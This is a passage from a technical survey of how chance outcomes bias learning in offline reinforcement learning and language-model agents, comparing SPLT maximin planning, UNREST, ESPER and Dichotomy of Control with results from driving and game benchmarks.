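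A direct test would fine-tune agents on lucky successes and check whether they then take worse risks. The closest experiments of 2025 and 2026 do not settle this. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated produce wholesaler that an agent manages for 90 days. They fine-tuned a model on 44 high-profit runs by stronger models and let it take over on day 60 in 24 cases. The fine-tuned model never earned more than the original run. But in 17 cases it stopped early because of malformed tool calls or overlong outputs, and these failures would hide any effect of luck.

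Bansal and colleagues then turned to reinforcement learning and rewarded each attempt only if it earned more than an archived run from the same day with the same random events. Sharing the random events makes the comparison fairer, but a yes-or-no reward could still favour gambles. If the archived run in the five-state example had taken a2, taking a2 again would only tie, while a1 would beat it half the time. Their results show no sign of this problem. In a business that the agent had not trained on, the number of runs losing more than $10,000 fell from 3 of 12 to 1.

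Chance can also slow learning without biasing it. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, defines the *luck share* as the fraction of the variance in reward that the environment's random events explain. Sakib trained a small tool-using model by comparing several attempts at each task, with faults in a quarter of eligible tool calls. Exposing all attempts at a task to the same faults raised the final success rate by an average of 5.1 percentage points over three training runs, but the result did not meet the preregistered criterion for faster learning. Because the method learns from failures as well as successes, this result is only indirect evidence about training on successes alone.

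In another experiment, bad luck made models too cautious. In *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026), 11 models each wrote a lesson from a single tool call and then chose a tool for the next task with that lesson in memory. When the more reliable tool had failed by chance, the models switched to the worse one in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the memory held an irrelevant note. A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no such effect. However, these models read their lessons instead of training on them, and they could see each tool's full record.

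When other agents are involved, an action's success rate also depends on who those agents are. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) studies models fine-tuned on negotiations with copies of themselves. In a partly competitive game, the models reached agreement with their copies 96.4% of the time. With humans, only 49% of games ended in a Pareto-optimal deal. The models improved mainly by reaching agreement more often, not by using better strategy.

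*Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) computes the share of games won after each move in each position and treats moves above 50% as good, rather than imitating whole winning games. This averages over the opponent's replies, so one lucky win counts for little if the same move usually loses. But the average still depends on the opponents in the data. Before training, the paper's model won 57% of games against a player that moved at random and 5% against the strongest search program, so a move that counts as good in data from games against one opponent can count as bad in data from games against another.

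## Does separating the policy from the world model remove the bias?

Separating the policy from the world model does not remove the bias on its own, but it makes it easier to build a planner that does. Villaflor and colleagues trained one model for the agent's actions and another for the environment's responses, then searched for the behaviour whose worst case was least bad. Their method, the SeParated Latent Trajectory (SPLT) Transformer, never crashed in a small driving test. When they kept both models but searched for the behaviour with the best possible outcome, the car crashed in 31% of trials.

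### How the SPLT Transformer plans

Both models are *variational autoencoders*, which compress each training example into a short code and reconstruct the example from it. The code is a latent variable, meaning that it does not appear in the data and the network learns what to use it for.

In training, each model's encoder reads a whole segment of a recorded trajectory, including the later steps, and outputs a code of a few binary digits. The decoder then predicts each step of the segment from the earlier steps and the code. The policy decoder predicts actions, and the world decoder predicts states, rewards and returns. These predictions improve if the code carries information that the earlier steps lack. For example, a policy code might come to mean "follow closely", and a world code might come to mean "the oncoming car turns across the lane". A second term in the loss, weighted by β, penalises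 codes that carry a lot of information.

Neither decoder takes a target return. Each makes a single prediction for a given history and code, so one policy code and one world code together produce one imagined trajectory. The program chooses an action as follows:

1. List every policy code and every world code. Each has at most four binary digits, which gives at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs.
2. For each pair, let the policy decoder predict the next action.
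3. Let the world decoder predict the reward, the next state and the return from there on.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the planning horizon, then add the predicted rewards to the last predicted return, with a discount on later amounts.
5. For each policy code, find the lowest total under any world code, and choose the policy code whose lowest total is highest.
6. Execute the first action, observe the real next state, and start again.

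Step 5 applies the maximin rule to policy codes. The decoder takes the predicted states into account, so a code can describe how to react to them rather than a fixed list of actions. For example, a code for following closely can include braking when the car ahead slows down. The first action depends only on the policy code, so the agent can choose it without knowing which future will occur. Replanning at every step also lets the agent speed up again once a danger has passed.

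The search needs little computation because both codes stay fixed for the whole plan. The driving experiments used 32 pairs of codes and a horizon of five steps, which requires 32 × 5 = 160 rounds of prediction. A horizon of ten steps would require 320. If the search chose among the 32 pairs again at every step, there would be about 34 million possible trajectories after five steps and about 10¹⁵ after ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports that SPLT took 9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 256 for the Trajectory Transformer and 1.6 for the Decision Transformer.

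This shortcut suits traffic, where a driver's intention often stays the same throughout a short plan. It works less well for a series of independent random events. Ten coin tosses, for example, have 1,024 possible results, too many for 16 world codes to represent.

### The braking test

The small driving test, the car-following experiment mentioned earlier, takes place on a straight road. The agent's car starts at 7.5 to 10 metres per second, with another car 10 to 20 metres ahead at the same speed. In half of the trials, the lead car brakes hard at the last possible moment, stops just before the 70-metre mark and then continues. In the other half, it immediately speeds up to the maximum of 10 metres per second. The agent cannot tell in advance which will happen, and it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second each second.

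A trial lasts ten seconds or until the car crashes. The reward is the distance travelled in metres, minus 100 for a crash. A fast car covers nearly 100 metres if the lead car speeds up. If the lead car brakes, the fast car crashes before the 70-metre mark, for a return below −30.

Villaflor and colleagues collected about 100,000 steps from standard car-following controllers, some of them aggressive enough to crash. They trained each method with three random seeds and ran 100 trials. The table gives means and standard deviations across seeds.

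| Method | Return | Trials without a crash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best controller in the data | 78.6 | 100 |
| SPLT | 78.5 ± 0.2 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer, hand-tuned target | 73.4 ± 0.8 | 100 |
| Decision Transformer, best controller's average as target | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 100 |
| Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a value-based method | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 100 |
| Trajectory Transformer, relaxed filter | 67.3 ± 5.6 | 91.7 ± 5.8 |
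| Trajectory Transformer, default settings | 58.8 ± 0.5 | 100 |
| Behaviour cloning | 58.0 ± 1.0 | 100 |
| SPLT, best case instead of worst case | 46.6 ± 9.0 | 69.0 ± 0.9 |
| Decision Transformer, maximum target | 28.5 ± 0.4 | 50 |

The experimenters tuned the Decision Transformer's target by hand, trying 12 multiples of the highest return in the data, and 0.86 worked best. They considered this value arbitrary and expected it to be hard to find in a more complex environment.

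The two SPLT rows are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the planning rule. Both versions model the policy and the world separately, yet one is the safest planner in the table and the other is among the most dangerous. The paper does not test a joint model that takes the minimum over its predicted futures, so the results do not show that separation was necessary.

The test also favours a worst-case planner. The lead car brakes half the time, and the penalty for a crash is larger than the total reward available in a trial, so the safe behaviour also has the best average return. A planner that averaged over the two futures should make much the same choice.

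### Results in a driving simulator

Larger tests used the NoCrash benchmark in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, where a car follows set routes through a suburban town. Villaflor and colleagues trained their models on about 300,000 steps of driving by autopilots of varying aggressiveness, which succeeded on 95.45% of their routes in dense traffic. The models received six numbers, including the car's speed and the distance to the vehicle ahead, rather than camera images. For each method, three trained networks each drove 25 routes in a second town four times, for a total of 300 drives.

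| Method | Success on NoCrash (%) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Best autopilot in the data | 100 | 2.75 |
| IQL | 99.0 ± 0.8 | 2.84 ± 0.09 |
| SPLT | 96.3 ± 2.1 | 2.71 ± 0.04 |
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 96.0 ± 3.3 | 2.72 ± 0.02 |
| Behaviour cloning | 95.3 ± 0.4 | 2.51 ± 0.0 |
| Decision Transformer, maximum target | 92.0 ± 7.1 | 2.72 ± 0.03 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0 ± 2.8 | 2.67 ± 0.1 |

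SPLT clearly outperformed the Trajectory Transformer here, with about 22 more successes in 300 drives. It had only three more successes than behaviour cloning, although it also drove faster. The Decision Transformer with the maximum target had fewer successes than SPLT, but its results varied so much between the three networks that the difference could be due to chance. IQL, which does no explicit planning, had the highest success rate and the highest speed.

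The Leaderboard benchmark adds lane changes and highway driving. The training data were about 1.2 million steps from a single autopilot. The total score combines route completion, collisions and traffic infractions.

| Method | Total score | Completion (%) | Collisions per km | Infractions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer, tuned target | 70.4 ± 4.8 | 97.5 ± 3.6 | 1.5 ± 0.8 | 2.4 ± 0.4 |
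| Autopilot | 70.1 | 100 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| SPLT | 68.5 ± 3.9 | 94.6 ± 7.7 | 1.9 ± 0.5 | 2.3 ± 1.1 |
| IQL | 66.5 ± 8.5 | 100 | 2.1 ± 0.2 | 2.1 ± 1.5 |
| Decision Transformer, maximum target | 63.4 ± 13.4 | 96.2 ± 5.4 | 1.7 ± 1.9 | 2.7 ± 0.7 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 55.7 ± 9.8 | 66.2 ± 12.4 | 3.2 ± 1.8 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 51.7 ± 8.7 | 95.3 ± 5.4 | 4.6 ± 1.0 | 2.4 ± 1.2 |

These results are weak evidence about optimism bias. If a high target made the Decision Transformer reckless, it should have collided more often than SPLT, but it collided slightly less often on average. Perhaps the data, which all came from one autopilot, contained little reckless driving for a high target to select. Behaviour cloning, which does not seek a high return, had the most collisions, so collisions in this benchmark must have other causes too.

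The tuned Decision Transformer matched SPLT on NoCrash and scored slightly higher on the Leaderboard. Its best target return was 0.6 times the highest recorded return on NoCrash and 0.5 times on the Leaderboard. Finding these values required trial drives, which a purely offline learner cannot make. But SPLT also needed tuning, with a search over the number of code digits, β, the planning horizon and the history length.

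Tests with simulated robots give the method some further support. On the nine mostly deterministic D4RL datasets from the early comparisons, SPLT averaged 72.9, below both the Decision Transformer and the Trajectory Transformer. Li and colleagues later tested all three on three robot tasks with added randomness, where SPLT averaged 93.0, the Decision Transformer 83.8 and the Trajectory Transformer 89.6. One would expect this change in ranking if SPLT's advantage came from handling randomness.

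### The cost of planning for the worst case

The maximin rule ignores how likely the worst case is. If the courier's drawbridge were down 99 days in 100, the bridge would average 6.94 points and the ring road would give 6. A maximin courier would still take the ring road, because the bridge can return 1.

In SPLT, a world code for a rare event can rule out a behaviour as easily as one for a common event. But a rare event may not have its own code. Suppose a crash lowers the return by 100 points and happens in 1% of cases. If it shares a code with ordinary driving, and that code covers an eighth of all cases, crashes make up 8% of the cases with that code. The decoder learns the average return for the code, so its prediction falls by 8 points instead of 100. The planner can therefore be too cautious about one rare danger and give almost no weight to another, depending on how training divided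 events among the codes.

Li and colleagues found SPLT too cautious when they retested it in CARLA. They collected 30 hours of driving by the simulator's autopilot in four towns and made the other vehicles less predictable by varying their speed and detection range. The table shows results in a town outside the training data. A higher infraction score means fewer violations.

| Method | Driving score | Success (%) | Route completion (%) | Infraction score |
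|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 75.3 ± 1.3 | 68.6 ± 5.1 | 95.8 ± 1.1 | 77.5 ± 1.6 |
| UNREST | 62.9 ± 4.0 | 57.5 ± 5.4 | 90.0 ± 6.0 | 62.9 ± 3.8 |
| SPLT | 56.4 ± 6.1 | 39.5 ± 9.5 | 48.2 ± 9.7 | 70.7 ± 8.3 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 54.8 ± 2.2 | 52.0 ± 4.4 | 77.0 ± 4.6 | 56.0 ± 5.0 |
| IQL | 52.2 ± 3.3 | 44.2 ± 2.2 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 62.6 ± 6.2 |
| Decision Transformer | 47.6 ± 1.2 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 4.9 | 47.3 ± 3.4 |
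| Behaviour cloning | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 36.3 ± 8.6 | 77.1 ± 7.8 | 47.0 ± 4.8 |

SPLT had the best infraction score of any learned method, but it stood still in many scenes and completed less than half of the route on average. In a town from the training data, it completed only 36.7%. Standing still probably improved its infraction score, since a stationary car breaks few rules. However, the retest used SPLT's default settings, and SPLT had completed 94.6% of the route in the original Leaderboard test. The retest therefore shows only that the method can become too cautious.

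The overall driving scores are harder to interpret than the separate measures because they don't follow CARLA's official formula. That formula multiplies route completion by a penalty factor of at most 1, so an average score cannot exceed average completion, yet SPLT's average score is higher than its average completion.

### Being cautious only when the outcome is uncertain

Li and colleagues' UNREST keeps the Decision Transformer but removes the most chance-dependent part of its target. Instead of a world model, it uses two networks that predict the distribution of the return. One takes the history up to the last action as input, and the other also takes the state that followed. If the new state changes the prediction a lot, the environment's response strongly influenced the return. UNREST measures this change at every step as the KL divergence between the two distributions.

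Steps above a threshold count as uncertain. Between uncertain stretches, the target covers only the rewards up to the next uncertain stretch, and the model also receives the number of steps the target covers. During an uncertain stretch, the target is blank and the model imitates the recorded driver. When driving, the program decides whether a state is uncertain by looking up the five most similar states in the training data.

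In the five-state example, the target would end before the coin toss. UNREST would then copy the data and earn 2.5, which is better than the 0 from a target of 10 but worse than the 5 from always taking a2. The method avoids favoring the lucky action but doesn't learn which action is better. Its measure of uncertainty also doesn't depend on how far apart the possible returns are. Learning whether a2 returned 6 or 4 gives one bit of information, as does learning whether a1 returned 10 or −10.

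Li and colleagues adapt the bound by Brandfonbrener and colleagues to these shorter targets by replacing the episode length H with the number of steps the target covers. The bound grows with the square of this number, so shortening the target from 1,000 steps to 100 makes the bound 100 times smaller if nothing else changes. But the bound gives no guarantee about what happens after those steps. The method also requires that driving can be divided into separate tasks, such as one junction and then the next.

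UNREST had the best driving score and route completion of the learned methods in both towns. Its lead over SPLT in the new town was 6.5 points, with standard deviations of 4.0 and 6.1 over three seeds, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Here too, more caution reduced progress. In the familiar town, a variant that used a simple rule to treat every potentially uncertain state as uncertain improved the infraction score from 70.2 to 72.6 but cut route completion from 83.8% to 43.8%.

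### Luck inside the latent codes

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) object in *Dichotomy of Control* that SPLT only moves the problem into its latent variables. An encoder that receives a whole trajectory also receives the outcomes of chance events, and it can encode them in the latent variables. A policy latent might then represent both the driver following closely and the lead car happening to speed up, although the agent can control only how closely it follows.

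The weight β doesn't solve this, because it limits how much information a code holds, not what kind. Yang and colleagues call the choice of β "lose-lose" because a large β leaves the codes with too little information to represent different behaviours, while a small one lets them also hold information about chance events. SPLT sets β to 0.01 or less. Yang and colleagues instead train their codes to exclude information about chance events.

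This objection is most serious for a method that picks the code with the highest recorded return, since that code may just mark the lucky episodes. SPLT has some protection because it tests each policy code against every world code. Suppose one policy code in the five-state example stood for "took a1 and won 10". The policy decoder would choose a1, but a world code for losing would still give −10, so the planner would reject that policy code. The protection fails if no world code represents the loss. It also weakens when the two codes conflict, such as a policy code from episodes where the lead car sped up and a world code in which it brakes. The training data contains few such combinations, so the world decoder has to extrapolate.

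*Scalable Decision-Making in Stochastic Environments through Learned Temporal Abstraction* (Luo, Pettet and colleagues, 2025) presents L-MAP, a later planner that changes both what the codes contain and how the planner chooses among them. L-MAP assigns a code to each short sequence of actions without using the return. Otherwise, the same actions could receive one code after a lucky outcome and another after an unlucky one, and the planner would overestimate the value of the first code. The planner then samples several outcomes for each code and averages over them with a tree search, instead of taking the minimum.

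On 12 datasets from two simulated robots with random disturbances, L-MAP averaged 68.6, compared with 46.3 for the Trajectory Transformer, 53.4 for IQL and 61.5 for Conservative Q-Learning. On the ordinary versions of these robots, L-MAP averaged 90.3 and the Trajectory Transformer 87.7, so most of the gap between them appeared only with randomness. A risk-averse method, 1R2R, averaged 48.7 but beat L-MAP on four of the 12 datasets. Luo and colleagues did not include SPLT or any driving tasks, so averaging and worst-case planning with latent codes have still not been compared directly.

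### Worst case first, average later

Recent driving planners often combine the two rules over time. A planner has to choose the car's next movement before observing what the other drivers do, but it will have more information a second or two later. *Contingency planning* therefore searches for a first movement that suits all the plausible futures and a separate continuation for each.

*Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) compares several ways of combining the costs of predicted traffic scenes. Considering only the most likely scene, or weighting all scenes by their probability, could underrate rare but dangerous ones. Using the worst scene over the whole plan avoided this optimism but was often too conservative and did not reduce collisions. The best method used the worst case until the predicted futures diverged and probability weights after that. Its average collision rate was almost two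 thirds lower than that of using the worst case throughout.

Other planners with the same structure handle possible futures differently. *CoPlanner* (2025) generates several futures that share a short opening segment and scores a plan by their plain average. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) guards against traffic that may be hidden from view, while also planning to continue normally if the road is clear. In its experiments, this kept the collision guarantees and eliminated sudden interruptions. The paper leaves weighting several possible futures by learned probabilities to future work.

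Although the evidence is noisy, maximin also made vehicles hesitant in a cooperative setting, where a partner seldom takes the worst action available. Morales and Ferreri (2026), in *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers*, simulated two small vehicles travelling together. When each vehicle planned for the worst action its partner could take, their progress score was 0.054 ± 0.034 lower than under a rule that maximised their joint benefit. On anticlockwise routes, stalls rose from 0.08 to 0.42 per run.

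### World models that expect a safe ending

A worst-case planner can only guard against futures that its world model predicts. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) shows that the model can fail to predict bad outcomes even when it is separate from the policy and takes the car's planned path as an input. Most driving datasets contain almost no collisions, so a model trained on them learns what follows a dangerous situation almost entirely from cases that ended safely.

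The researchers gave two existing video models, Vista and GEM, the start of 100 real accident recordings and the path the car actually took. Half a second before impact, Vista predicted a collision in 9% of cases and GEM in 12%. In one example, a van was crossing the car's path. In Vista's prediction the van vanished, and in GEM's the car stopped although the planned path continued. If every predicted future avoids the collision in ways like these, even the worst one is safe, and a maximin planner has no reason to brake.

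A new model trained on both routine driving and accident videos predicted 86% of the collisions. It also predicted a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the same source as the accident videos, compared with 2% for the older models. Crashes were heavily overrepresented in its training data, so its predicted crash frequency may not be a good estimate of the real probability. Any error in that frequency matters more for a planner that averages over predicted futures than for one that uses only the worst.

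The better predictions also improved decisions. In 200 difficult simulated scenes, two driving systems each proposed a path, and only one path was good. Using Vista to choose between them scored 0.637, and using the new model scored 0.783. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959. In six trials with a real van and a pedestrian dummy, the researchers compared each model's choices with those of the human driver. Once the dummy had entered the van's path, the new model chose to brake at all 30 decision points, and Vista at only 9. Before the dummy moved, Vista made no mistakes, and the new model chose to brake too early three times.

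A planner can overestimate the value of its chosen plan even if the model has no systematic error. Suppose two plans are both worth 5 points, and the model's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 1 point too high or too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the higher estimate is 5.5 on average. *SAFER* (2026) proves a general version of this result for driving planners and notes that the search tends to favour plans unlike those in the training data, where the errors are largest. This overestimation comes from errors in the model, so it can occur even if the environment is deterministic. A more thorough search doesn't remove it. With a perfect search, the loss compared with the best available plan is at most the sum of the model's errors on the chosen plan and the best one.

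## Can a model be conditioned on something luck does not affect?

It can, if each episode's label describes what the agent did and leaves out how chance events turned out. In the five-state example, every episode could be labeled with the average return of all episodes with the same action, which is 0 for a1 and 5 for a2. A user who asks for the highest label, 5, then gets a2. ESPER, by Paster and colleagues, and Dichotomy of Control, by Yang and colleagues, are both methods from 2022 that use this idea. They keep the supervised training of the Decision Transformer but replace the recorded return with a learned label. This change is consistent with Russo's diagnosis that the failures described in both papers come from a success criterion that differs from the real objective. Good labels are hard to find for long episodes, because no two drivers behave identically and the records don't mark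 which events were luck.

### When a label is safe to condition on

Let I(τ) be a label computed from a whole trajectory τ, such as its return, its final state or the number of a group it belongs to. The user picks one value of the label, z, as the goal. Suppose the network has learned exactly how often each action occurred, given the history h and the label z. Paster and colleagues call the goal *consistently achievable* if the resulting policy always produces a trajectory with the label z. Their Theorem 2.1 states that a goal found in the data is consistently achievable if and only if, at every step,

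P(s′ | h, a, I(τ) = z) = P(s′ | h, a)

In words, once the history and the action are known, the label must not change the odds of any next state.

The return fails this test in the five-state example. The winning state follows a1 half the time, but among episodes with a return of 10 it follows a1 every time. The action passes, because the winning state still follows a1 half the time among episodes labelled "a1".

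The "if" half follows from the earlier comparison of predicted and real trajectories, with the label z in place of the return. The policy copies the action terms, P(a | h, z), and the environment supplies the transition terms, P(s′ | h, a). If conditioning on z leaves the transition terms unchanged, the policy produces only trajectories labelled z, in the same relative proportions as in the data, so it always achieves its goal.

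The theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the "only if" half, Paster and colleagues argue that a policy that always reaches z produces only trajectories labelled z, so conditioning on the label changes nothing. This is true of the policy's own trajectories, but the condition concerns the recorded ones. Suppose a courier is equally likely to be sent to either of two streets, and the recorded drivers always parked legally in the first street but only half the time in the second. Among episodes with legal parking, the first street appears two times in three rather than half the time, so the condition fails. But a policy conditioned on legal parking still parks legally every time in both streets. A goal becomes unreliable only when some chance event can make it impossible, as losing the toss does for a return of 10. The gap does little harm in practice, because ESPER relies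 on the "if" half.

Yang and colleagues found a different error in an earlier version of the theorem, which wrongly included policies that ignore the history. Their counterexample has two decisions, each 0 or 1, and no randomness in the environment. One group contains the episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the other contains (0, 1) and (1, 0). A policy that remembers its first decision can repeat it and stay in the first group. A policy without memory chooses at random both times, so half its episodes fall in the other group. Paster and colleagues corrected the theorem to require memory, but found that policies without memory work well in practice.

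### How ESPER groups episodes by behaviour

ESPER is short for "environment-stochasticity-independent representations". Its training has three phases:

1. Assign each trajectory to a cluster whose code says nothing about chance events.
2. Compute the average return of each cluster.
3. Train a policy to predict the action from the state and that average.

In the clustering phase, one network takes in a recorded trajectory and outputs a discrete code. Two other networks use the code. An action predictor estimates the action from the state and the code, and a transition predictor estimates the next state from the history, the action and the code. Training alternates between two losses. The transition predictor minimises

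L(φ) = average of −log p(s′ | h, a, code)

while the clustering network and the action predictor minimise

L(θ) = average of [ −β_act × log p(a | s, code) + β_adv × log p(s′ | h, a, code) ]

The last term is the transition predictor's loss with the sign reversed, so the clustering network's loss falls when the transition predictor does badly. Training two networks with opposed objectives is called *adversarial* training. A code that revealed how a coin landed would help the transition predictor, so the clustering network is trained to leave that information out of the code.

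A code that is the same for every episode carries no information, so it would satisfy the adversarial term perfectly. The action term rules it out because it would be useless for choosing actions. The table shows the losses for four possible codes in the five-state example, calculated with natural logarithms and the weights that Paster and colleagues used for their gambling game (β_act = 0.01 and β_adv = 1).

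| Code | Action loss | Transition loss | L(θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every episode | 0.69 | 0.69 | −0.686 |
| Action taken | 0 | 0.69 | −0.693 |
| Lucky or unlucky | 0.69 | 0 | 0.007 |
| Exact return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The code for the action has the lowest loss. Its loss is lower than the constant code's for any positive β_act, because the transition predictor already receives the action and gets no new information from the code. The margin is only 0.007, though, which helps explain why Paster and colleagues list the balance between the two weights among the most important settings to tune.

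In the next phase, a network f learns to predict the return from the code by minimising the average of (R − f(code))². The best prediction under this loss is the cluster's average return. In practice, f also receives the first state and action, and it makes a separate prediction from every step onward, so each step gets an expected return-to-go, R̂. The last phase is ordinary return-conditioned training with R̂ in place of the recorded return:

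L(ξ) = average of −log π(a | s, R̂)

With ideal clusters, the only labels in the five-state example are 0 and 5, and a target of 5 selects a2. In the gambling game, the sure payment and the small gamble no longer share a label, because the sure payment averages 1 and the small gamble averages −2.5.

In a deterministic environment, the transition predictor can be accurate without the code, so only the action term matters. The ideal clustering then gives each trajectory its own cluster, labelled with its own return, and ESPER becomes ordinary return conditioning. Consistent with this, the methods scored similarly on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets in experiments by Paster and colleagues, where ESPER averaged 64.2, the Decision Transformer 62.7 and Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) 63.8.

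### Gambling, Connect Four and 2048

The usual benchmarks contain little randomness, so Paster and colleagues built three of their own. One is the gambling game described earlier, with 100,000 steps of random play as data.

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into columns, and the first to line up four wins. The agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Its opponent plays perfectly, except that 20% of the time it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column when it should. The agent moves first, so it can force a win by playing perfectly. It can also try to stack four pieces in the rightmost column, which works only if the opponent fails to block them. Half of the recorded games come from a player that is optimal apart from some random moves, and half from one that always tries the stack.

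In the puzzle game 2048, the player merges equal tiles into larger ones, and a new tile appears in a random place after every move. The agent gets a reward of 1 for building a 128 tile and nothing otherwise. The data are 5 million steps from a random player and a trained expert.

The table gives each method's best average return, with standard deviations over three seeds. The best possible score is 1 on every task.

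| Task | ESPER | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | −0.02 ± 0.24 |
| Connect Four | 0.99 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.80 ± 0.07 |
| 2048 | 0.81 ± 0.06 | 0.70 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.05 |

ESPER also followed its targets more closely. In 2048, changing the target moved its win rate anywhere between 30% and 80%. Training on all 5 million steps instead of 5% of them brought ESPER closer to its targets but made no difference to return conditioning, as expected if the error doesn't come from a lack of data. In the most direct test of the mechanism, Paster and colleagues trained ESPER on the gambling game with many different settings and found that the agents earned less when their codes helped the transition predictor.

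ESPER's lead over CQL is less certain because Paster and colleagues tuned ESPER for each task but ran CQL with a software library's default settings.

Paster and colleagues report conflicting Connect Four results for return conditioning. They write that it could not average more than 0.2 (winning 60% of games), but their table lists 0.8 (winning 90%). In an appendix, they repeat the tests with a small ordinary network in place of the Transformer, and there return conditioning scores 0.24 ± 0.15. Perhaps the text refers to the small network and the table to the Transformer. The paper doesn't confirm this, and the two networks scored almost the same on the other tasks (0.56 and 0.57 on 2048). *Latent Plan Transformer for Trajectory Abstraction* (2024) also lists 0.8 ± 0.07, but its scores for all three methods match the original table exactly, so they were probably copied from it.

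A rough calculation also leaves it unclear how far ESPER leads return conditioning, and whether return conditioning did better or worse than CQL. The result depends on how often the near-optimal player won, which Paster and colleagues don't report. If stacking on the right wins 20% of games and the near-optimal player won almost every game, about one recorded win in six came from stacking. An agent that stacks in one game out of six, and wins the rest, averages about 0.7. If the near-optimal player's random moves left it with only 20% wins, the same calculation gives 0.2. ESPER scores higher than either figure.

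### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. The first returns 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, while the second always returns 10. A model conditioned on a return of 100 chooses the first action, which returns only 1 on average.

Their method has no target return. An encoder compresses the coming steps of a trajectory into a latent variable z, and the policy learns to predict actions from the history and z. Two constraints limit what z may contain. For every history and action,

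MI(r; z | h, a) = 0 and MI(s′; z | h, a) = 0

The *mutual information* MI(x; z) measures how much z reveals about x. It is the average KL divergence between the distribution of x given z and the distribution of x alone, so it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The constraint on s′ is the condition from Theorem 2.1, and the constraint on r extends it to rewards.

The SPLT Transformer limits the total information in a code, whether that information concerns luck or the agent's actions. Recording whether the long shot paid off takes only 0.08 bits, because a win is so rare, while recording which of two equally common actions the agent took takes a full bit. A limit loose enough to let the code represent the action would therefore easily let it represent the win too, and the apparent value of the long shot would then rise from 1 to 100.

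Mutual information is hard to compute directly because the distribution of outcomes for each code is unknown. For the reward, it can be written as

MI(r; z | h, a) = average of log P(r | z, h, a) − average of log P(r | h, a)

The last term doesn't depend on z, so training can ignore it. To estimate the other term, Yang and colleagues train a scoring network f to tell the outcome that really followed from outcomes drawn at random from the dataset. This is a *contrastive* estimate. The network maximises

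average of [ f(real outcome, z, h, a) − log( average of exp f(random outcome, z, h, a) ) ]

where an outcome is a reward and a next state. The more z helps to pick out the real outcome, the higher this quantity can go. The encoder learns to lower it, with a weight β, and to help the policy predict actions. Training is therefore adversarial here too, although f only has to recognise outcomes and not predict them.

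The program uses two more networks to pick a code for the trained policy. One learns which codes occur from a given starting state, and the other, V(z), learns the average return of episodes with code z. The program samples many codes from the first network, scores each with V and passes the best one to the policy. In Yang and colleagues' example, the code for the long shot scores 1 and the code for the sure payment scores 10, so the agent takes the sure payment. The method averages over luck when it estimates V, and it maximises only over the agent's behaviour.

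### What the consistency theorem guarantees

Yang and colleagues call a policy *consistent* for a code z if V(z) equals the average return that the policy really earns with that code. This asks for less than consistent achievability, which requires every single trajectory to match the goal. They prove that consistency holds for every code in the data if both mutual-information constraints hold and two assumptions are true:

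- Given the history and the action, the recorded rewards and next states have the same probabilities as in the real environment.
- The policy and V contain no training error.

The proof resembles the one for ESPER. Zero mutual information means that rewards and transitions have their true probabilities within each code. Every trajectory is then as likely under the policy as it was among the recorded episodes with that code, so the average returns are equal.

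The first assumption fails if the recorded agents knew something that the records omit, as the couriers who phoned the bridge keeper did, and no constraint on the code can fix this.

A second theorem covers policies without memory, provided that rewards and transitions depend only on the current state and action. The counterexample with two decisions does not contradict this theorem, because rewards add up step by step. Suppose the first decision gives a reward of 1 or 3 and the second gives 2 or 6. The episodes (0, 0) and (1, 1) return 3 and 9, which average 6. A policy without memory also produces (0, 1) and (1, 0), which return 7 and 5, so the average over all four episodes is still 6.

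A policy can be consistent without being good. In the five-state example, a code with the same value for every episode would predict a return of 2.5 and earn 2.5. The theorem ensures that the program ranks the codes correctly, but the best code can be no better than the behaviours the codes distinguish.

In practice, the constraints are also enforced only through penalties, so the code can still contain some information about luck. The penalty measures this leak in bits rather than by its effect on the estimated return, and a leak of 0.08 bits is enough to make the long shot look worth 100 points. Picking the code with the highest estimate also favours codes that V happens to overrate, much as a planner favours plans that its model overrates.

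### Tests of Dichotomy of Control

The simplest test is the earlier bandit with a rarely chosen good action. Yang and colleagues trained on 1,000 samples and varied p, the good action's share of the data, from 0.1 to 0.5. As the theory predicts, return conditioning chose the two actions equally often at every value of p. Dichotomy of Control came close to the best possible average return, which is 0.9 when p is 0.1.

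FrozenLake is a small grid game in which the agent may slip sideways instead of moving in the intended direction. Each version's dataset held 100 episodes from a trained agent that sometimes acted at random. When 30% of its actions were random, the Decision Transformer, Dichotomy of Control and a variational method with a general limit on information performed similarly. At 50%, Dichotomy of Control performed best at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the other two barely improved on behaviour cloning, while Dichotomy of Control still learned a reasonable policy. The benefit therefore depended heavily on the quality of the data, which makes sense because more of the high returns in good data come from good play.

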